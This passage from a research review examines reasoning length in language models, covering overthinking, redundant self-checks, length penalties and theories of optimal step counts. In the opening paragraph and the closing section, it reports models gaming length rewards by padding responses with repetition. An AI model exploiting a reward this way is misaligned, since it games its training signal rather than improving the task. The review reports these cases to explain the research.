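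In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a reward that favoured shorter responses when the answer was right and longer ones when it was wrong, so that the model would think for longer about problems it had failed to solve. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, which was an easier way to get the length reward than finding a new way to split the problem. The researchers had to add a penalty for repeated phrases.

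## How much of a long response is redundant, and do the checks correct anything?

A model that isn't penalized for using more tokens can keep writing after it has found its answer. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) named this overthinking, or using many more tokens than the model needs to reach its answer. When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, for the sum of 2 and 3, it gave 13 solutions in a 901-token response. The first solution took 39 tokens and was correct. Later ones counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and redid it in binary and in Roman numerals.

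Chen and colleagues then ran this model and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of maths problems, from primary-school arithmetic to MATH500, and used another model to split each response wherever an answer appeared. Most responses contained two to four solutions. In more than 92% of the responses that reached the right answer at some point, the first solution was already correct, and that solution generally took up less than 60% of the tokens.

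The second solution often repeated the first one's method as a double-check, while the third more often tried a different method. The models also gave more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.9 at the two hardest, although its responses to hard problems were longer. This is the opposite of what would be useful, since repeated solving should help most where errors are likely.

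Everything after the first right answer counts as waste in these figures, but only someone who already knows the answer can identify that point. In up to 8% of the responses that reached the right answer, a later solution was the first to find it. On MATH500, where QwQ-32B-Preview scored 93.0%, that could account for as much as seven points of accuracy.

### Cutting a response short

A model may also be able to answer before it has stated any answer. Zhai and colleagues measure redundancy in a way that allows for this. They divide a correct response into $N$ steps, mainly at paragraph breaks and before words such as "so" and "wait". They keep the first $k$ steps, insert the marker that ends the model's reasoning, add the words "The final answer is", and let the model write at most 64 more tokens. If $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which this forced answer is right, the redundancy of the response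 is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}.$$

A 40-step response whose first 10 steps are enough thus has a redundancy of 75%.

The researchers gave four reasoning models 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, and sampled three responses per problem from each model. Of the 2,520 responses, 1,880 were correct. As a cross-check, they had GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, read the same shortened responses and give an answer.

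| Model | Benchmark | Average steps written | Median steps needed | Redundancy, model's own answers | Redundancy, GPT-4o-mini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
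| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

Redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% when judged by the models' own answers. In six of the eight rows, a single step was enough for at least half of the correct responses. Redundancy was lower on harder problems, but was still 46% to 85% at the hardest of MATH-500's five levels. Zhai and colleagues attribute the redundancy to rewards that do not penalize length.

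The models needed many more reasoning steps on hard problems. The average $k^*$ rose from between 1 and 5 steps at the easiest level to between 16 and 32 at the hardest, but redundancy stayed high because the responses also became much longer.

The percentages are less exact than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. When Zhai and colleagues varied their rule for dividing responses into steps, they got about 76% for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 each time, although their main result for the same model and benchmark is 69%. The measure also excludes every problem on which a model failed or reached the 8,192-token limit, and those problems likely need the most reasoning.

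### Could the models have answered with no reasoning?

The first step of a response may do little more than restate the problem. A model that answers correctly after such a step might have done so without it. Zhai and colleagues started at $k = 1$ and give no result for $k = 0$, so it is unknown how much the first step contributes.

When one step is enough, redundancy equals $1 - 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps the model wrote. On GSM8K, QwQ-32B needed 1.2 steps on average and wrote 23, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B needed 1.5 and wrote 5.5. Their redundancy scores, 92.5% and 67.5%, differ mostly because QwQ-32B wrote more after the steps it needed. Redundancy is therefore a reasonable measure of waste on easy problems, but a poor guide to whether reasoning matters on problems that require it.

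In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Qwen3-8B without a separate thinking phase scored 95.9% on the easy questions but only 14.0% on the hard ones. GSM8K and MATH date from 2021 and are now easy for strong models. Their problems and answers may also be in the training text, in which case a model could recall an answer without working it out.

Three responses from DeepSeek-R1 show the range of cases the measure covers. One problem says that the domain of $\log x^2$ is $x < a$ or $x > b$ and asks for $a + b$. The model wrote 86 steps, but the first was enough for the right answer, 0, which is also easy to guess. Another problem asks for the number of ways to seat people around a table when certain people may not sit together. The first of 141 steps sets up the count by inclusion and exclusion (adding and subtracting overlapping cases). When forced to answer after this step, the model was right,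 so it must have done the calculation without writing it down, unless it guessed the answer or had memorized it. In a problem about converting a number to another base, all 45 steps were necessary.

The seating response is 99% redundant, yet its first step decomposes the problem. The remaining 140 steps count the cases, recount using different cases, and test a smaller example. A response can therefore be highly redundant even when the model has split up the problem, and the redundancy can mean that the model no longer needs to write out the parts.

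Lucky guesses also lower $k^*$, because it marks the first correct answer among many forced ones. For responses of more than 30 steps, Zhai and colleagues tested about 30 cutting points. If the model had an independent 5% chance of guessing correctly at each one, it would guess correctly at least once in 79% of responses. Neighbouring cuts usually lead to similar answers, so the real effect is smaller, but lucky guesses always raise the measured redundancy.

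With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, redundancy was only 31% to 60%. It fell most for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, from about 91% to 31% on MATH-500. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Qwen3 may also be better at maths than GPT-4o-mini, and so able to finish a problem from an earlier point. GPT-4o-mini could also see the problems and may have solved some easy ones unaided, so even the lower figures don't isolate what the written steps contribute.

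### Why an average does not say where to stop

A user can't remove the 69% redundancy by deleting the last 69% of every response, because the necessary part varies from one response to the next and finding it requires the right answer. When Zhai and colleagues cut correct MATH-500 responses at a fixed fraction of their length, they had to keep at least half of each response to reach 75–85% accuracy on problems the model had already solved.

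A simple stopping rule tested on DeepSeek-R1 ended the reasoning when two consecutive steps finished with the same number. It shortened responses by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. The model often restates an intermediate result before using it, which triggered the rule before the model had settled on an answer.

Another test removed one step at a time. This changed the answer in 80 of 8,507 removals on MATH-500 (0.9%) and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K (4.1%). But if a response derives the same subgoal twice, removing either derivation has no effect, while removing both might. Later steps can also repeat the removed step's result. The test therefore shows that few steps are individually necessary, not that 99% of them could be removed together.

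### Does reflection make a right answer more likely?

A response can contain many unnecessary steps and still depend on one check that catches a mistake. Liu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses were more accurate when they contained reflection. They took the MATH questions on which at least one of eight responses contained reflection. For each question, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

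Responses with reflection were therefore more accurate on slightly more than half of the questions, which is close to what chance would produce if reflection had no effect. Suppose that 80% of responses to a question are right whether or not they contain reflection, and that half of them do. The measured difference in accuracy would still have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Counting the questions with and without a gain cannot separate such noise from a small real effect. The average size of the difference would be more useful for that.

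The comparison also didn't control when the model reflected. If it reflects mainly when an attempt is going badly, the responses with reflection would have been less accurate without it, and equal accuracy would mean that reflection helped.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, found a clear negative association for one form of reflection, a change of approach partway through a response. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and had GPT-4o label more than a million responses from different stages of training. About 6% contained a change of approach, and the share did not rise during training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, responses with a change were right 14.4% of the time and the others 32.7%.

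This gap of 18 points shrank to about 8 in a regression that compared responses to the same problem. More than half of it therefore came from the model changing its approach more often on problems it tended to get wrong. The remaining 8 or so points could have a similar cause, since the model may change its approach when an attempt is already failing.

The researchers also ran an experiment that avoids this difficulty. After the model had answered, they prompted it to reconsider. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as the second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Reconsidering can therefore help a model even if its spontaneous changes of approach tend to accompany wrong answers. Some of the gain may come simply from the extra tokens in a second attempt.

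### Checks after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked how the answer changes within a response. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and a program judged whether each candidate was right. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of the language model's marks.

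More than 90% of the time, the next candidate answer was the same as the previous one, whether right or wrong. A wrong answer changed to a right one usually less than 2% of the time. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. As in the study by Chen and colleagues, the models produced more candidates on easier problems.

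The 2% figure understates how well the checks work, because most first answers have no error to correct. A fairer measure is how often a wrong candidate is followed by a right one. In two models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on long solutions, this happened only about 4% to 6% of the time.

Those few corrections can still matter. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one:

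| Benchmark | Accuracy, full response | Accuracy, stopped at first answer | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% |
| Average of five benchmarks | 84.7% | 80.9% | 29.9% |

On MATH500, accuracy fell by three points, which more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Across the five benchmarks, errors rose by a quarter. The loss in points was largest on the two AIME sets, which gives some support to the view that checking helps most on hard problems. The detector may have caused some of these losses by stopping at lines that did not yet contain an answer.

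Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, found the same stability in the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On MATH500, the first complete answer matched the final one in 95.78% of responses, with little difference between easy and hard problems.

They also measured how much of the reasoning comes after the final answer first appears. Across six benchmarks, this part made up 39.8% of the reasoning in correct responses and 42.5% in incorrect ones. The model therefore spent about the same share of its reasoning confirming wrong answers as confirming right ones, which suggests that these checks hardly distinguish between the two.

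However, the tail as Chang and colleagues define it cannot contain a successful correction. If a check replaces an earlier answer, the tail starts only where the new answer appears. The 40% figure therefore measures how much the model writes after reaching its final answer, and the 95.78% figure is the evidence that checking rarely changes an answer.

### Penalizing repeated checks

Chang and colleagues then trained the model to write shorter tails. A wrong answer earned zero, and a right answer earned

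$$R = 1 - \beta L_{\text{tail}},$$

where $L_{\text{tail}}$ is the number of tokens in the tail and $\beta$ is the price of each one. For the smaller of their two models, $\beta$ was 0.0002, so a typical tail of 1,400 tokens reduced the reward to 0.72. They used *DAPO*, with a cap of 8,192 tokens in both training and testing. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
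|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 44.7% | 52.0% | 5,195 | 2,449 |
| 7 billion parameters | 55.2% | 61.6% | 4,931 | 2,137 |

Responses became less than half as long while accuracy rose by six to seven points. This doesn't show that checking had been making the models less accurate, because many of the original responses ran out of tokens. On AIME 2024, 351 of the smaller model's 480 responses reached the token limit before the reasoning ended. Averaged over four benchmarks, about 23% of such unfinished responses already contained the right answer and would have finished if less text had followed it. Some of the gain probably also came from ordinary training on 33,000 maths problems.

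MATH500 provides better evidence, since the cap affected far fewer responses there. The smaller model's average response length fell from 3,112 tokens to 1,513, while its accuracy barely changed (85.1% to 84.7%). So about half of the original text was unnecessary on these problems, at least for a model trained to do without it.

Training must have considerably shortened the text before the final answer as well as the tail, even though the reward did not directly penalize the length of that earlier text. After training, the tail made up 14.2% of the smaller model's reasoning, down from roughly 40%. If only the tail had shrunk, responses would have become about 30% shorter, but they became 53% shorter. The penalty also gives the model no direct reason to stop rechecking a wrong answer, because a wrong answer earns zero at any length.

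### Checks made along the way

Chang and colleagues distinguish rechecking a finished answer from checking intermediate steps, where a mistake can still affect everything that follows, and they do not claim that all verification is useless. The accuracy of a first answer already includes the benefit of any checks the model made before reaching it, so *First Try Matters* cannot show how much those checks contribute.

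In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in responses from four reasoning models. They often found that about a third or more of the steps were reflective. In Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others reconsidered the approach. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

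Checks that rarely succeed can still be useful over a whole response. If a response has 100 steps, of which 33 are reflective and 16 are rechecks, a success rate of 5% to 15% per recheck means roughly one or two corrections. One correction may be enough to make the final answer right.

Long and colleagues tried to skip only the unnecessary checks. They collected past rechecks and labelled each by whether it had found an error. Whenever the model began a new recheck, their software looked up similar cases and, if most had found no error, inserted a short message telling the model to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. The software did not interrupt changes of approach or rechecks whose similar cases had found errors more often, so the result supports skipping only selected checks.

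When a model does explicitly correct a step, the new step tends to be better. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared steps before and after local checks that explicitly corrected them. The original steps were right 64% of the time, and the corrected ones 84%. Of the corrected steps, 20% fed into a right final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. Many of these "corrections" must have replaced steps that were already right, but overall they removed more errors than they introduced.

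Models can also find errors when asked to. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tested this by planting a single mistake in each of a set of arithmetic chains and equation solutions, then asking Qwen3-4B-Instruct for the earliest wrong step. The model named exactly that step in a substantial share of its replies. This task is easier than checking its own work, where the model doesn't know whether there is a mistake.

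### Does the model use the checks it writes?

A check may be correct and still have no influence on the answer. To test individual steps, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, altered the numbers in them. They made the model answer immediately after a step and recorded the probability it gave to its original final answer. Then they changed the numbers in the step slightly and measured how far this probability moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

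$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

If the earlier steps are intact, a large change means that the answer depends on this step. If the earlier steps are altered, a large change means that this step can lead the model to the answer without their support.

On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering such a step moved the probability by an average of at most half a percentage point. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps left its accuracy largely intact, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

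Some of the low-scoring steps were checks. In two examples, Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers before a check but left the check itself correct. The model ignored the check in one example and gave a wrong answer, but followed it in the other and recovered the right answer. The researchers could also make the model use checks it had previously ignored, and correct the earlier error, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations while it processed the check. This suggests that the model can often use a written check but doesn't always do so.

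Most of the low-scoring steps were ordinary calculations, however, so the result isn't specific to verification. The method also misses any influence a step has through the text that follows it, as did the forced answers in the study by Bogdan and colleagues. A sentence such as "let's try another way" contains no numbers to alter, so the scores are a better guide to calculation than to planning.

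### What reflection may do during training

Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the finished model and acknowledge that reflection may improve exploration during training. For example, if a model's first answer to a hard problem is right 2% of the time, and it corrects 5% of its wrong answers, in line with the rate that Kang and colleagues measured, its success rate rises from 2% to 6.9%. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts with no right answer, and in groups of 16, the share with at least one rises from 28% to 68%. Checks that rarely succeed could therefore more than double the number of groups that provide a signal. On very hard problems the real rate of correction is probably below 5%, which would make the benefit smaller.

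Under GRPO, a late success reinforces the whole response, including the approach that finally worked. The model may then try that approach first the next time. If so, training would show up as better first answers, not as better checking. Kang and colleagues found this pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Gain from better first answers | Gain from later reflection |
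|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1, 7 billion parameters | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| MiroMind-M1, 32 billion parameters | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

The same pattern would appear if reinforcement learning improved the planning and calculation that lead to the first answer, and reflection played no part. It could also come from better checking of intermediate steps, which happens before the first answer and so counts towards its accuracy.

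Kang and colleagues also found that repeated checks can be useful as training material. They took correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the solutions after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest solutions covered only about half as many problems as the set with the shortest. Models fine-tuned on the longest solutions were still 4.05 points more accurate on average than those fine-tuned on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response.

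They suggest that such solutions expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a third solution often introduces a new method. When Kang and colleagues varied, from none to all, the share of solutions in which the model had corrected a wrong answer, accuracy and the rate of correction showed no trend.

Fine-tuning on fixed solutions involves no exploration, so it cannot show what reflection does in reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model with reinforcement learning and cutting off one copy's responses at the first answer throughout training. If reflection helps exploration, the copy without it should learn less from hard problems, even when researchers score both copies only on their first answers.

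## When do more reasoning steps raise accuracy?

Repeated checks seldom change an answer, but a model also uses steps to split a problem into parts it can handle. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory in which accuracy peaks at an intermediate number of steps, because adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances for error.

### Easier steps, more chances of error

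The theory concerns sums. A problem has $T$ additions, and the model solves it in $N$ steps of $T/N$ additions each. In each step it copies out the part of the sum it will do next and then writes the result. Let $\sigma$ be the chance of miscopying a token and $E$ the chance of a wrong result. Every step has to be right, so the accuracy is

$$A(N) = \alpha\,\big[(1-\sigma)(1-E)\big]^N.$$

The constant $\alpha$ covers the copying that the model has to do however it divides the sum, so it doesn't affect the best $N$.

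In the simplest version, both error rates are linear. Longer sums are harder to copy from, with $\sigma = T/C$, where $C$ is the longest sum the model's training prepares it for. Larger steps are harder to calculate, with $E = T/(NM)$, where $M$ measures the model's ability. The best number of steps is then

$$N^* = \frac{T}{M}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+1}, \qquad Z = W_{-1}\!\left(-\frac{1-T/C}{e}\right).$$

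$W_{-1}$ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which solves $we^w = x$ for $w$. (The printed theorem has a different argument for $W_{-1}$, which gives no real solution. The proof has this one.)

Take a sum with 18 additions, with $M = 20$ and $C = 600$, so that $\sigma$ is 3%. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives:

| Steps | Additions per step | Chance of a wrong result in each step | Accuracy |
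|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 90% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 45% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 22.5% | 31.9% |
| 6 | 3 | 15% | 31.4% |
| 9 | 2 | 10% | 29.5% |
| 18 | 1 | 5% | 23.0% |

Here $Z$ is about −1.27 and $N^*$ is 4.3, in line with the table. The best length rises with difficulty and falls with ability:

| Case | $T$ | $M$ | Best number of steps | Additions per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 20 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
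| Harder sum | 24 | 20 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| More able model | 18 | 40 | 2.1 | 8.4 |

The harder sum calls for more steps and also for slightly larger ones. Doubling the model's ability halves the best number of steps.

The linear version predicts the shape of the curve correctly but not its height. If halving a step only halves its error rate, the expected number of wrong results stays at $T/M$ however finely the model divides the sum, so accuracy can never exceed $e^{-T/M}$, which is 41% in the example. Decomposition can make a hard problem easy only if a step's error rate falls faster than its size.

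Wu and colleagues also consider more general error functions. They prove that accuracy eventually falls to zero as the number of steps grows, and that the best length has a lower bound that rises with task difficulty and falls with model ability. The best length itself may not change in the same way as its lower bound, so outside the linear case the theory supports these two trends in the best length but does not prove them.

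The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. A check that catches an error makes the final answer more likely to be right, but the formula treats the check only as an extra step that could fail. It therefore describes how a problem is split, but not the verification and restarts that make up much of a long response.

### Tests on a small model

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small GPT-2 models with five to nine layers, trained on sums of 12 to 80 additions. The training solutions handled between one and twelve additions per step, and a control token let the researchers set the step size. As the number of steps increased, accuracy rose and then fell. The number of steps that gave the highest accuracy was larger for longer sums and smaller for models with more layers.

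They report accuracies for sums with 24 additions. If failures are spread evenly over the steps, these figures also imply a failure rate for each step:

| Steps | Accuracy | Implied failure rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 94% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 89% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 68% | 1.6% |

Between 5 and 12 steps, smaller steps were no less likely to fail than larger ones, so each extra step lowered accuracy by nearly a percentage point. Steps of a single addition failed about twice as often as steps of five. This may be because copying out the next part of the sum was harder with single additions, where the model's training loss for copying was about three times as large as for steps of twelve. The theory assumes that copying is equally hard at any step size. The loss for the results differed by a factor of about 10,000, far more than a linear error rate would produce.

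The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with an outcome reward to a GPT-2 model that used these five lengths equally often. It came to favour five steps, the most accurate option. Their theory predicts this. If the model chooses length $N_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, which it controls through a score $\theta_i$, the gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,\big(A(N_i) - J\big).$$

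Training therefore makes responses of a given length more common if they are more accurate than the model's current average. The number of steps should move toward the most accurate number, whether the model starts with too few or too many.

But five steps was also the shortest of the five options, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model moved towards the best length or the shortest. The run also used PPO in verl, which divides by response length and so favours short responses when most answers are right.

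### Harder problems and larger models

To see whether the same trends hold in full-sized language models, Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on the hardest level of MATH problems. They showed each model worked examples at three levels of complexity to vary the length of its solutions, and sampled 60 solutions per problem. They counted each line of a solution as a step. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model.

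They also estimated the best length separately for each of 100 problems. With the smallest model, the correlation between best length and difficulty was 0.57, so difficulty accounted for about a third of the variation in best length. For four other Qwen and Llama models, the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47. Chance could produce some of this correlation, because with 60 solutions spread over many lengths, a single right answer at an unusual length can count as 100% accuracy at that length. If solutions to hard problems run longer, these lucky successes will tend to be longer too.

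*Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a similar peak across ten logical reasoning and state-tracking tasks and a range of models. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length from a different theory, which treats reasoning as a path down a tree. A tree with ten branches at each step can distinguish 10,000 outcomes in four steps, and one with a hundred branches can do it in two. In this theory, reasoning in steps lowers accuracy if the number of branches is below a threshold, and above it there is a best depth, which falls as models become more capable. The paper objects that Wu and colleagues rely on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty. It also points out that AIME problems vary too much in difficulty for one length to be best for all.

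*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) goes further and calls the final length an intrinsic property of the task and the model. In its experiments, different reinforcement learning algorithms led to similar lengths. This claim can't hold in general, because changing the loss lengthened responses in the Meituan experiments, and raising the length cap did the same in the smaller Ring-Zero model. The task and the model's ability may determine which length is best, but they don't always determine the length that training reaches.

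The theory also predicts that responses will eventually get shorter if training makes a model better at each step. Wu and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, however, got longer throughout training. They may have started so far below the best length that they never exceeded it, or the model may have added text that the theory doesn't cover.

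### Why short answers are right more often

When researchers pool responses to many problems, short ones are usually right more often. The length gap between right and wrong answers that Fatemi and colleagues found on MATH500 is one example. This doesn't show that brevity helps, because hard problems produce both longer responses and more errors. Suppose a model responds to one easy and one hard problem, and we divide its responses to each into a shorter and a longer half:

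| Problem | Shorter half | Longer half |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 tokens, 90% right | 1,200 tokens, 95% right |
| Hard | 4,000 tokens, 20% right | 6,000 tokens, 40% right |

On each of the two problems, the longer responses are right more often. But if we pool the responses from both, those under 2,000 tokens are right 92.5% of the time and the rest only 30%. Anyone who looked only at the pooled figures would conclude that length lowers accuracy.

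Comparing responses to the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled many responses to each question and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The shortest chains of thought were 25–50% shorter than the random ones and, on the maths benchmarks, more accurate by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The longest chains had up to 75% more tokens than the random ones and were 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate. The comparison excluded unfinished responses, so cut-offs do not explain the gap.

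Accuracy can rise with response length before it falls, as *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found by ranking the responses to each question by length.

Even on a single problem, however, a response can be long because the model made an early mistake, ran into a contradiction and started again, writing thousands more tokens. Such a response will probably be wrong, but stopping the model earlier wouldn't have made it right. Comparing the lengths of finished responses can therefore help a user choose among them, but it doesn't show how accuracy would change if the model wrote less.

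The confound also affects the result for model size. Wu and colleagues averaged over 30 randomly chosen problems per model, and they acknowledge that the solutions at each length came from different problems. Short solutions probably came more often from easier problems, which would make the best length look shorter than it is. The GPT-2 experiments avoid this by using a control token to impose each step size on the same kind of sum.

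### The best length after reinforcement learning

Nohara and colleagues instead varied response length through training. They trained three models on maths problems, both without a length penalty and with penalties of different strengths, and tested every resulting model on the same benchmarks. Differences in problem difficulty therefore can't explain differences between the trained models.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions was most accurate at an intermediate response length on all four maths benchmarks and, after training on code, on two programming benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when it trained without a length penalty and used more than 12,000. The pattern was weaker in Qwen3-1.7B, where training without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed training with the best penalty.

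AIME 2025, the hardest of the four benchmarks, was an exception because accuracy rose with response length over the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that even the longest responses were shorter than the best length for these problems, which fits the theory that harder problems need more steps.

One study found that short and long responses fail in different ways. It compared the most common answer to each problem across many samples. With short responses, the samples often hadn't settled on one answer, and the most common answer was wrong more often. With long responses, the most common answer was right on more problems than at any other length, but individual samples differed from it more often.

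Longer responses can lower a model's average accuracy even as its most common answers improve. Suppose a model's short responses are correct 95% of the time on one problem and 30% on another, and half of its responses to the second give the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 62.5%, and its most common answer is right only on the first problem. With longer responses, it gets the first problem right 70% of the time and the second 45%, and its wrong answers are all different. Average accuracy falls to 57.5%, but the most common answer is now right on both problems.

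The best response length could be longer for a user who takes a majority vote over many samples than for a user who takes only one. The scatter in the answers is also compatible with errors building up over many steps, since random slips lead to many different wrong answers. Cut-off responses are an unlikely cause, because doubling the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens did not remove the pattern.

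A length penalty could do more harm while a model is still learning to reason, because it might suppress long attempts before they become reliable. This study's evidence is mixed. The best test is Qwen3-4B-Base, the only base model of the three. A well-chosen penalty improved its accuracy on AIME 2024, but its most heavily shortened version did worst on AIME 2025.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which could already reason at length, strong length penalties lowered accuracy even when every run had the same computing time. Short responses take less time to generate, so the penalized runs completed more training steps but were still less accurate.

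The length penalty in the Qwen runs was also smaller for hard problems, because it multiplied length by the model's success rate on the problem. At a rate of one reward point per 100,000 tokens, a 10,000-token response would lose 0.09 points on a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 0.01 on one it solves 10% of the time. A penalty that ignored difficulty might interfere more with early learning.

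### Ring-Zero's three budgets

Ring-Zero lets researchers compare three reasoning budgets in one trained model. In the last stage of training, Tang and colleagues sorted questions into three levels of difficulty, each with its own system prompt and token limit. Users can then choose a low, medium or high budget by changing the prompt. The low, medium and high modes averaged 2,353, 8,085 and 20,817 tokens. The tests included AIME, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-style problems.

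| Test | Low | Medium | High | Gain, low to medium (points) | Gain, medium to high (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 68.8% | 90.8% | 91.4% | 22.0 | 0.6 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 61.3% | 80.4% | 86.3% | 19.1 | 5.9 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 65.3% | 84.8% | 86.4% | 19.5 | 1.6 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 52.5% | 74.1% | 78.4% | 21.6 | 4.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 54.1% | 70.8% | 72.7% | 16.7 | 1.9 |

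On AIME 2026, raising the budget from low to medium added 3.8 percentage points of accuracy per 1,000 extra tokens, while raising it from medium to high added about 0.05. These rates are approximate because Tang and colleagues report one average length for each budget, not a separate average for each test.

Raising the budget from medium to high removed 30% and 17% of the remaining errors on the two February HMMT sets, but only 7% on AIME 2026. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference, since the high budget also removed only 7% of the remaining errors on IMOAnswerBench, which had the lowest medium-budget score of the five benchmarks. Some problems may need an idea that the model doesn't find no matter how long its response is.

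The low budget's scores may partly reflect responses cut off at its limit of about 4,000 tokens. The high budget's scores may understate the value of long reasoning. Before the three-budget training, the model scored 93.2% on AIME 2026 with an extended context window, 1.8 points more than it scored with the high budget afterward. Tang and colleagues attribute this drop to a shortage of very long training examples and interference from training on the two shorter budgets.

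Tang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing that earlier model with and without the extended window. With no further training, the larger window added 0.7 points on AIME 2026, but 2.8 to 3.7 points on the harder tests, the three HMMT sets and IMOAnswerBench.

### Rewarding length directly

If length itself improved reasoning, rewarding longer responses should raise accuracy. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tried such a reward on Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter model that accepts images. They trained it with GRPO on questions about where objects are in a scene. Without the length reward, its accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, rose from 55.6% to 66.0%, but its reasoning shrank to generic remarks, such as a plan to measure the distance to each object followed immediately by an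 answer.

The researchers added 0.001 points per token to the reward to encourage deeper reasoning. A right answer and the correct format each earned 1 point, so 500 extra tokens were worth half as much as a right answer. Responses grew much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. When asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person, the model kept repeating that the giraffe was not above the person, not below the person and so on, until it ran out of tokens.

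GRPO probably strengthened this incentive, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which magnifies small differences in reward when they come only from length. Yeo and colleagues' length reward had led to similar repetition.

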